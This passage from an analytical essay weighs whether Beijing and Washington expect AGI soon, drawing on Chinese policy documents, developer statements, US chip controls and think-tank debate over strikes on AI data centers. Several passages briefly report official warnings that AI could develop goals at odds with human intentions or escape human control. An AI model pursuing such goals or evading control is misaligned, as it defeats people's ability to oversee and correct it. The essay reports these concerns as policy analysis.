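Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a more general reason to expect slow change. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country's rise depends more on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, than on inventing the technology first and dominating the new industry, which is the common explanation. He thinks this is especially true of general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which are useful in almost every industry.

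Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, and the United States came out ahead in two of them. Before the First World War, Germany led the United States in chemistry, but American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of their economy, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and important kinds of computer chip, but the United States adopted computers more widely.

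New technologies have usually taken decades to spread. The first commercial power stations opened in 1882, yet in 1900 electric motors drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories, according to the economist Paul David. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned factories laid out around a central steam engine.

If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in building the best models should matter little. The balance of power would shift gradually, as in the bargaining example when the loss was spread over five years and gave no reason to attack.

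Ding's theory is mainly about economic power. Nuclear weapons changed the military balance without spreading through industry, and an AI system might design a weapon that did the same. Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the theory to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), using the example of electricity, whose military effects were broad but slow to appear. The main disagreement is over whether AI is more like electricity or the atomic bomb, and the history of electricity can't settle it.

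AI-focused analysts can reply that the effects of every earlier technology were delayed while people learned how to use it. AI that automates research could work out its own uses, redesign factories, write the software and train the staff.

AI would speed up the arrival of new weapons most where research causes the delay. Suppose a weapon takes 10 years to design and another 20 to manufacture, deploy and learn to use. If AI cut the design time to 2 years, the total would still be 22. To cut the total to 5 years, AI would also have to speed up factories, government purchasing and military training. Hacking could be an exception, because a government can copy a new cyberweapon to thousands of computers in a day. AI might therefore change the military balance in cyberspace long before it affected undersea warfare.

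Hao Chen, a Harvard researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, doubts that better models will spread by themselves. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he notes that Tesla had advanced self-driving technology but still needed years of work on factories and suppliers before it could mass-produce competitive cars. Chen expects progress in AGI and in diffusion to help each other, and doesn't see the two as alternatives. That is plausible, but it makes his view harder to test, because an AI breakthrough would not count against it.

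### Evidence that would separate the two views

AI adoption has so far been faster than forecasters expected. According to Todd, superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

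Naam finds that the gap between tests and real work is growing, whereas it should shrink if AI is learning to overcome the obstacles to its own use. AI spreads most easily at AI companies, because their staff understand it and their work is mostly digital. If the gap persisted even there, that would be strong evidence that AI spreads slowly elsewhere.

The AI Futures Project's forecast will have failed if, at the end of 2027, leading AI companies are still competing to hire human researchers and have not deliberately slowed down. If AI has replaced those researchers, output in industries such as construction and shipbuilding should soon start to grow unusually fast, provided that automated research does help technology spread through the economy faster. Several years of ordinary growth would instead mean that the AI-focused analysts were right about when AI would automate research, but that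 Ding was right that new technology changes national power slowly.

The most useful measure for assessing the risk of war would be the time between an advance in AI and its large-scale military use. If navies deployed AI-designed submarine detectors in large numbers within a year or two of their design, rivals would have little time to adapt. A delay of ten or fifteen years would give China time to build the countermeasures that Fearon describes.

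## Chinese documents and developers as evidence of how Beijing sees AGI

China would use force to stop an American lead in AGI only if its leaders expected such a lead and feared it. Most of the evidence about what they expect is public and comes from Party and government documents, leaders' speeches, state spending, and statements by Chinese AI developers.

### How specialists read official texts

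Chinese leaders seldom explain their decisions in public, and reporters can't easily find out what the leaders argue about in private. China specialists therefore study official texts and give more weight to those with more authority. A decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee or a five-year plan guides the whole government. Documents from the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below these, followed by ministry notices and the plans of provinces and cities. A professor's article in a Party newspaper shows that the Party tolerates an idea, but it is much weaker evidence of what leaders believe than these documents are.

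The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party, holds "collective study sessions" at which an outside expert lectures. These sessions can signal which issues senior leaders consider important, according to CSIS's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十四次集体学习时强调*, which translates the official report of a January 2026 session on future industries.

Specialists also track the phrases officials use. Officials repeat approved wording almost exactly, so a new phrase or the disappearance of an old one may reflect a decision. In May 2026, the head of a state research academy wrote in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, that faster development of AI was a "strategic question" for China (Yu, 2026, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). Xi had used the same phrase at a Politburo session in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The Party's basic explanation of why AI mattered had stayed the same despite enormous changes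 in the technology.

Because statements are easy to make, specialists check whether spending matches them. ChinaTalk's staged debate, set in early 2025, compares several budgets. The Bank of China had promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, and some of that was for robotics and new materials. Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year on computing, while Amazon alone had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. These figures show that American companies were investing far more in AI than Chinese ones. They are weaker evidence of what the two governments expect, because Amazon's spending reflects the company's expectations rather than Washington's.

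### The Chinese term for AGI

Translators usually render 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) as AGI. *Tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", so the term can describe either AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks or any program that does several jobs, such as a chatbot that translates letters and writes code. An official who promises to support it may therefore be thinking of a scientific revolution or of better office software.

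Chinese writers use both senses. *Does China care about AGI?*, an essay from Chan's newsletter High Capacity reproduced by the online library Personal Learnings, quotes a Chinese text that equates the term with "strong AI", which can draw on past experience to solve unfamiliar problems creatively. That is close to the usual meaning of AGI. The essay also cites measures that Beijing's city government issued in 2023, in which the same term sounds more like general-purpose AI. Because the term is ambiguous, specialists look at the words around it and at what officials did next.

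### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

In 2017, the State Council published a national AI plan that aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The planners measured success largely by the size of the industry, with a 2030 target of more than 1 trillion yuan for core AI businesses. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks readers could safely take 通用人工智能 to mean general-purpose AI at that time, but she argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk, that this is no longer true.

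The skeptic in the ChinaTalk debate points out that the government's priorities in those years were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. A much-publicized AI "megaproject" spent only about $300 million on dozens of small research projects. The 2017 plan is therefore strong evidence that Beijing wanted to lead in AI but almost no evidence that it was thinking about AGI.

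In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, for an "innovation ecosystem" around it, and for efforts to prevent its risks. It was the first time China's top leaders had used the term. ChinaTalk's believer argues that they must have discussed human-level AI, because everyone was talking about it that spring. The skeptic replies that a commentary in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, later explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialized AI. The industry ministry then made AGI a funding priority, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described aimed to build data centers with 1,024 advanced chips by 2025, about 1% of the number in the largest American clusters.

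These follow-ups are good evidence that the 2023 statement did not start a race to AGI. They are weaker evidence about what Politburo members believed, because a ministry may misunderstand its leaders or lack the money to do what they want.

In April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. The official report, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), stresses self-reliance, practical applications and orderly development. Xi also called for new laws and for monitoring of AI's risks. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and interprets Chinese technology policy, published *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, in which one contributor concluded that China thought it could win the competition through adoption, without racing toward an "elusive" AGI. The contributor noted that this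 fitted the priorities for science Xi had announced in 2020.

According to Qian, however, the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who thinks that AGI must not only process data but also sense its surroundings, including people, and adjust its actions accordingly. Xi and his colleagues had therefore heard from someone who takes AGI seriously, even though their public message was about applications.

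China's main AI policy of 2025 was AI Plus, which promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, scientific research, education, health care and other fields. The slogan had appeared in the 2024 Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of priorities. The State Council's detailed guidance, issued in August 2025, calls for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which China could achieve without AGI.

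### The five-year plan of 2026

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence." The next sentence is about general-purpose large models, which have a different name in Chinese. Qian argues that 通用人工智能, the phrase translated as AGI, can't simply mean general-purpose AI here, because the drafters treated the two as separate kinds of work. This is the clearest evidence in any of the major documents that Chinese planners mean AGI when they use the term.

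The plan's word "explore" commits the government to very little, and AGI does not appear in the executive summary, so the plan's mention of AGI is not evidence of a crash program. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that AGI is coming soon. That month's Government Work Report introduced a different phrase, "new forms of smart economy", which the World Internet Conference (2026) took as a sign that AI was moving out of the laboratory and becoming a foundation for industrial growth.

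The plan fits Johnson's argument in *China Brief* that Beijing is pursuing AGI and wide adoption together. It fits Chan's view almost as well, because it focuses mostly on the use of AI and has one phrase on AGI research.

### What leaders said in 2026

In January, Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution. According to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech*, he grouped it with quantum computing and biotechnology as one of today's leading technologies. In February, Premier Li Qiang led a State Council study session on AI. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reported that he wanted innovation, industrial growth and applications to raise the quality of China's development.

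Xi gave his most important speech on AI on July 17, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The full text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), never mentions AGI. Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which took decades to spread. But he also asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", insisted that AI must always remain under human control, and called for better measures to "forestall loss of control." These remarks suggest that he sees AI as more than improved factory software, although he was addressing foreign guests at a meeting on AI governance, where a host would probably raise such concerns whatever he privately thought.

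The official commentary on the speech, Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), repeated the question about thinking machines but left out loss of control, asking instead for AI to be "safe and controllable", an older and vaguer phrase. An analyst who tracks official phrases would conclude that not every official had to mention loss of control yet.

Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, saw Xi's attendance as a sign that Beijing was raising AI from a technology priority to a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. In the speech, Xi complained about unequal access to AI. He warned against a widening gap between rich and poor countries and, in an apparent reference to American chip controls, against governments that stretch the idea of national security too far. He did not describe American AI as a threat to China's survival.

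China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, came closer to that in September, when he published an essay on six risks from AI. One was a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen thought hostile use of AI could endanger China's institutions and ideology and expose weaknesses in critical systems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). The AI-focused analysts also expect Beijing to fear for the regime. But a foreign government could spread propaganda or break into networks using AI far weaker than AGI, so Chen's essay doesn't show that he expects AGI.

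In the same week, China dismissed American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering". The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that Beijing is more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise found officials focused on spreading AI through the economy in ways they could monitor and steer.

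Two months later, *Qiushi* published its warning about an "intelligence explosion". As jacquesthibs explains, some Chinese readers understand the term, 智能爆发, more loosely as an "intelligence burst". The article also warned that AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers think the article may reflect only the journal's own view. The article did not call for slower development.

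In February, a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about the dangers of superintelligence. China Daily published the interview in English in *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the heading "Better slow than sorry". By November, the Party's theory journal was discussing the same subject.

The *Qiushi* warning shows that at least some people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously, but not that they want to stop the United States from building it first. An AI that escaped everyone's control would harm both countries, which gives each a reason to cooperate. A motive for preventive war would come instead from the fear that American AI would work as Washington intended.

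### The specialists' case against the race

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 Wire China essay by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, makes this case most directly. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising step toward AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. They find no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and note that the top leaders have not made AGI a national target. They argue that the real race is among American companies, and that these companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to oppose regulation. The essay appeared before the new five-year plan, so its account of national policy needs a small correction, but the plan sets no date or budget for AGI.

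*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026) describes a "full-stack" policy in which Beijing supports everything from chips and data centers to models and applications. Such a policy would also be useful to a government that wanted AGI, so Chan's argument that China doesn't want AGI depends more on where officials direct their effort than on what they are building.

In August 2025, Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, who researches China and AI for him, wrote in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI and that the United States risked falling behind China, which was more interested in using existing AI. Schmidt had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* five months earlier. The two positions are compatible, because China could be uninterested in superintelligence today and still be ready to sabotage an American project later.

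Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, also argues against the idea of a finish line. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he says that China's best models were once 12 to 14 months behind America's and are now two or three months behind, despite tighter chip controls, and that a lead in software can't last when rivals can copy it. He compares the race to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In his comparison, the United States is hunting the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares by putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and schools.

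Graylin's comparison to a stag hunt assumes that the United States needs China's help to build superintelligence, because a lone hunter in the game can't catch the stag. He needs to prove this, since most AI-focused analysts think the United States could do it alone. His point about copying is stronger. If Beijing expects to match any American model within a few months, it has much less reason to fear an American lead.

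Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) makes the milder point that the word "race" obscures how the two countries' goals differ. Sheehan told Derek Thompson, a journalist who interviewed a dozen experts, that Americans ask of every advance whether it means AGI is close, while China's leaders don't view the same advance with AGI in mind (Thompson, *How China Thinks About AI*, 2026). Despite this low interest in AGI, Sheehan says AI is now by far the technology China's leaders care about most.

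### The CNAS lenses

Jacob Stokes's CNAS paper *Superpowers and AGI* describes four ways to interpret whether, and how seriously, China is pursuing AGI. Stokes thinks China's approach is best understood as a messy, still-developing mix of all four, with AGI rising on Beijing's list of priorities.

This fits a country in which companies, ministries and scientists want different things, and it explains how a five-year plan can mention AGI while the premier talks about applications. But almost any new document would fit a mixture of lenses. To test Stokes's view, an analyst would have to say in advance how much of each lens to expect, such as what share of state computing would go to AGI research by 2028. Stokes recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI, which could supply such figures.

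### Chinese developers

Some of China's most important developers aim to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows that Liang is still committed to that goal. His private remarks are more convincing than a public statement would be, although founders also have reason to impress investors. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's ultimate goal. He reasons that wages make up half of world economic output, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

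Several sources suggest that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously. ChinaTalk quotes Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, who called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years." Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who describes himself as an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese companies care more about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe. jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

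China also has prominent doubters. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts China's interest in practical problems with an American search for answers to philosophical questions. Baidu's Robin Li said before 2026 that the best AI was still far from AGI.

Qian's essay is the most detailed account of how Chinese researchers hope to reach AGI. American laboratories mostly expect AI to write code and run experiments that produce better AI, which then improves itself again. Many Chinese researchers want the cycle to pass through the physical world:

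- A model learns from images and sound as well as text.
- It builds a "world model", which predicts what will happen if it takes an action.
- A robot takes the action, and the result becomes new training data.

A robot learning to stack boxes, for example, would predict that a box will balance, see it fall and correct its prediction. Local governments have paid for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots generate this kind of data by practicing real tasks. Robots can't repeat physical actions as fast as a computer can run code, so this route should be slower than the American one. If it is the right route, a sudden American breakthrough is less likely, so Chinese leaders who believe it is right have less reason to panic.

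Chinese laboratories are also doing much of what American ones do, but describe it differently. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days and fed its own experience back into training. In February 2026, the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian considers both attempts at self-improving AI, though neither organization used the term. She doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automated programming is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI.

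This weakens one of the specialists' main methods, because anyone searching Chinese documents for "AGI" or "recursive self-improvement" would have missed both projects. It also weakens the AI-focused analysts' usual reply, because a laboratory can make progress toward AGI without Beijing deciding to race.

### State-backed research on AGI

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University research center that translated the 2025 Politburo report, has long taken China's interest in AGI more seriously than most. Its 2023 paper *China's Cognitive AI Research* drew on experts' assessments of Chinese scientific papers and concluded that China was working toward AGI, as it publicly claimed. A later CSET study described Wuhan as a testing ground for AI that learns from a whole city's data, with the aim of reaching AGI without relying only on large language models.

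The state also supports institutes devoted to AGI. The best known is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose head, Zhu Song-chun, wants machines to acquire values by living among people. Another, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, predicted that in 2026 world models would become the main path to AGI.

These institutes show that the Chinese state is willing to fund AGI research, but not that it expects results soon, just as government funding for nuclear fusion doesn't mean that officials expect fusion power within five years. Scientists also have to describe their work in terms that win grants. Qian finds state-backed laboratories using AI Plus to justify AGI research, so some of the money Beijing thinks it is spending on applications may be funding AGI research.

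Scientists' ideas can also influence officials. The five-year plan encourages AI that handles several kinds of input, AI agents, robots and swarms of cooperating systems, all of which Chinese scientists had already been naming as steps toward AGI. Qian takes this as a sign that their ideas are reaching China's top leaders. Officials could also have chosen these technologies for their commercial value, because China's workforce is shrinking and the country, according to Graylin, accounts for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide.

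### What public texts may miss

Gewirtz raised the possibility that Beijing has a secret program, and public documents can't rule it out. But secrecy can itself reveal a program. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. Leading Chinese AI companies still publish detailed papers with their major models, as Graylin points out. A secret program would also need many thousands of advanced chips, which China is short of, and enough electricity for foreign intelligence agencies to notice. Even so, CSET warned that the United States and its allies lacked the means to follow Chinese research in enough detail.

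Conversely, Beijing may not know what its own companies are doing. Graylin says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025.

Texts can also lag behind beliefs. A five-year plan takes years to draft and many offices have to approve it, so the 2026 plan partly reflects what officials thought in 2024 and 2025. Beliefs can change a great deal between plans. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe climate change was serious only after a turning point in the late 2000s. They then worked hard to cut emissions, even in industries where energy security gave them no reason to. He thinks AI safety could follow the same course if leaders come to see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. Belief in AGI could presumably spread in the same way.

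The shortage of chips is harder to interpret. A government that could not win a race to AGI might talk about applications instead, and researchers without enough computing power might come to favor theories in which it matters less. Qian thinks this happened to some extent, and that the constraints and the beliefs developed together. If so, a larger supply of chips could change what Chinese leaders say about AGI, and perhaps what they think.

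Beijing's treatment of foreign chips helps to distinguish a lack of interest in AGI from a lack of means to pursue it. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that, as of spring 2026, Nvidia had not sold any H200s there. If Beijing had expected AGI within two or three years, it would probably have bought every chip it could. Limiting imports could make sense if it expected AGI in the late 2030s or feared that Washington would cut off the supply again.

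An example with invented numbers shows why actions like this are more informative than speeches. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% belief that Beijing is committed to reaching AGI soon. A committed government might still publish documents about applications, to avoid alarming Washington, so the analyst gives that a 60% chance. For an uncommitted government, the chance is 95%. After reading the documents, the analyst's belief falls only to 14%:

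0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.14.

A government committed to AGI would hold back its own work if it limited chip imports to hide that commitment. If a committed government had a 20% chance of imposing such limits and an uncommitted one had a 60% chance, the same calculation would lower the analyst's estimate that Beijing is committed from 14% to 5%. With these invented figures, the import limits lower the odds by a factor of three, compared with only about 1.6 for the documents. Different figures would give a different result.

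The public record therefore supports the China specialists' account of what Beijing was doing up to mid-2026, but gives weaker support to their account of what Beijing believes now, because the newest texts, which discuss loss of control and an intelligence explosion, depart most from that account.

### Less risk or a later alarm

If China's leaders don't expect AGI soon, they have no reason to attack American data centers to prevent it. They may also dismiss American talk of permanent dominance as salesmanship. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can let American companies solve the hard problems first. Mueller argued that a government that expects to catch up cheaply loses little by waiting. Each calm year also gives China time to protect its nuclear forces and both governments time to agree on rules.

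Beijing's calm about AGI may end suddenly, and that would be dangerous. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Qian quotes, warned in December 2025 that if China came to believe in AGI late, it would find it harder to catch up, and that dangerous outcomes were very possible. The theory of preventive war supports his warning, since it predicts that a declining state is most likely to attack when it faces a large and rapid loss of power. If the Chinese government became worried in 2027, it could buy chips, build data centers and negotiate. But if it became worried only after an American company had automated its research, it might have a few months to respond, and sabotage might be the only thing it could do in time.

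Delay would have to make the alarm considerably more dangerous to be worse overall. Suppose, as for the invented analysts A and B, that the risk of war is 15% if both governments see AGI as imminent and 5% if they don't. If a calm China has a 50% chance of a late alarm, its total risk reaches 15% only if a late alarm would bring a 25% risk of war:

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 5% = 15%.

If a late alarm is certain, any figure above 15% makes delay the worse option. Analysts have good reason to find Beijing's calm disturbing if they are sure that AGI is near, and can reasonably welcome it if they doubt that.

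If Chinese leaders became alarmed very late, they might also have nothing useful left to attack. Once American companies had copied a finished system to many protected sites, a strike would no longer prevent its use, and Chinese leaders would have to rely on their nuclear deterrent, as Fearon expects. The most dangerous time would be earlier, when they were already alarmed but still thought they could stop the system.

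Changes in spending might give earlier warning of that period than changes in official language. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a sharp concentration of resources together with a new tone in public statements. In early 2025, China had enough AI chips for several of the largest clusters, but their owners had spread them across many small clusters. An order to combine those chips, or an end to the limits on foreign chips, would be stronger evidence of alarm than another article in *Qiushi*.

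## American policy and summit diplomacy as evidence of how Washington sees AGI

By Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, a state that already has AGI has more reason to attack than a state that is about to fall behind. The United States is more likely than China to develop AGI first, so American beliefs about AGI matter at least as much as Chinese ones. American leaders often talk about beating China at AI but seldom explain what winning would mean. Some people who promoted the idea of a race have profited from it.

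### Who promoted the race

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

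The military contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Scale's Alexandr Wang ran a newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War." Two months later he co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*.

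Companies also cite the race with China to oppose regulation. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

These interests don't make the claims false, and Transformer accepts that some promoters have sincere concerns. The interests also conflict. Nvidia earns more if it can sell chips to China, and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which would face weaker competitors if China had fewer chips, wants tighter export controls. Since both companies can say they want to beat China, an official who says the same reveals little about what they expect from AI.

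Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded RAND and CSET, which Transformer lists among the influences on President Biden's AI policy. Transformer's article also draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it does not independently support his view that China isn't racing to AGI.

### A race to AGI or a race for markets

Belief in a race to AGI was strongest under Biden. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, his administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer attributes the controls partly to concern about AGI. Jason Matheny, who helped prepare them, had studied existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, three ideas became popular among policymakers: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to get it would dominate the others.

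In the theory of preventive war, those beliefs make an attack tempting. Biden's officials responded with export controls, which slow a rival at much less risk than bombing it. Their choice is consistent with a real fear of Chinese AGI, but we can't tell from it whether they would have used force if the controls had failed.

Trump's officials disagree about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, a technology investor who ran AI policy until he left the administration in 2026, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack." In a race defined this way, the loser gives up sales and influence that it could win back later, so it has no reason to attack before a deadline.

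Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 relies on deregulation, new data centers and wide adoption of American technology, but its promise of "global dominance" makes it easy to confuse with a race for the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner predicted. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said the plan's opening line had made life hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

### Chip controls

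If American leaders thought Chinese AGI would be a catastrophe, they would probably have restricted China's computing power consistently. They have not, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August 2026 New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

| Date | American decision | China's access to computing power |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Less |
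| April 2025 | Trump stops sales of one of the last AI chips Nvidia could offer in China | Less |
| May 2025 | Trump revokes a Biden rule limiting chip sales to most countries | More, through data centers outside China |
| July 2025 | Trump allows the Nvidia sales again, for a share of the revenue | More |
| By spring 2026 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 | More, though Beijing limits imports |
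| November 2026 | A new rule covers remote access to chips | Less |

The July 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell the chips to China followed a meeting between Trump and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Until then, the government had called those sales a threat to national security. A president who expected the chips to help China win a decisive contest is unlikely to have approved the sales in return for a share of the revenue. Sacks defended the sales on strategic grounds, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. That argument makes sense if the competition will last for decades, but much less sense if AGI is two years away.

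The November 2026 rule closes a gap left by earlier decisions. After the Biden rule was gone, some American companies concluded they could freely sell advanced chips to Chinese firms operating abroad. Since November 19, exporters have needed licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is the Trump administration's clearest move back toward Biden's approach, although a government worried only about commercial competition might have done the same.

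### Military adoption

The armed forces are adopting AI quickly. The Pentagon began using a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, and an AI-assisted system called Maven has suggested targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran. These uses show that commanders value current AI, but they would value it whether or not they expected AGI.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is more informative. The company refused to supply AI to the military without assurances that it would not be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned its products from military use. If Hegseth thought the United States was near the end of a race for national survival, he would have had a strong reason to avoid a fight with a leading American developer. But the National Security Agency kept access to Anthropic's Mythos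 model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. One recently departed official said giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament."

Mythos also showed how fast American policy can change. In May 2026, Trump abandoned a draft order requiring safety reviews of new models, partly because Sacks and others argued that the reviews would help Chinese competitors. In June, alarmed by what Mythos could do, the government barred all foreigners from accessing it, including some of the engineers who had built it. It lifted the ban two weeks later without a public explanation. By August, it had told the leading developers that it would review their new models after all. A foreign government could learn little from this about how Washington would react to a Chinese breakthrough, except that the reaction might be sudden.

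Washington has no official doctrine on how it would respond if China were about to reach AGI, and neither the Action Plan nor the chip controls set one out. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons", but The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Trump has not explained his objectives for AI.

### Proposals to use force

Think tanks have discussed force more openly than the government has. Hendrycks and colleagues included strikes on data centers in their account of deterrence. A CNAS commentary (December 2025) described a debate in which proposals ranged from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to "military preemption" to stop anyone from building AGI. It recommended humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

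The proposal that drew the most attention was in Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on August 27, 2026. Its nine recommendations include that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI program, and that it open diplomatic channels with China. The executive summary does not mention bombing or data centers.

Stokes discusses attacks in the body of the report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes one passage saying that a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, and another suggesting that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes calls strikes on data centers the most dangerous option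 and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event in early September, he said that the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary.

Some press accounts left out these qualifications. Within about two weeks of publication, the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented a proposal to rehearse a decision as a call to attack. An AI-generated summary, the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), presented it in a similar way.

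Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Chinese nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, took the idea seriously because Stokes had worked in the White House. According to yam News' *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), Hu wrote that China should treat a strike on its AI data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States. He said his aim was to deter an attack. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but his response suggests how a think tank's contingency planning could convince people in Beijing that Washington has hostile plans.

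Stokes, who made the proposal, is a specialist in Asian security, not an AI-focused analyst. He has written on Taiwan and on China's nuclear decisions, and he began considering strikes when he asked what a government might do if AGI were imminent. Officials who ran his exercise might well conclude that they should never order a strike.

Data centers have already been attacked in the war with Iran. Georgia Tech cites reports that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit an Iranian state bank's data center in Tehran in March 2026, and that Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai in April. Military planners may now more readily see data centers as targets. But the war had begun for other reasons, and Iran has no nuclear weapons.

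### The Beijing and Washington summits

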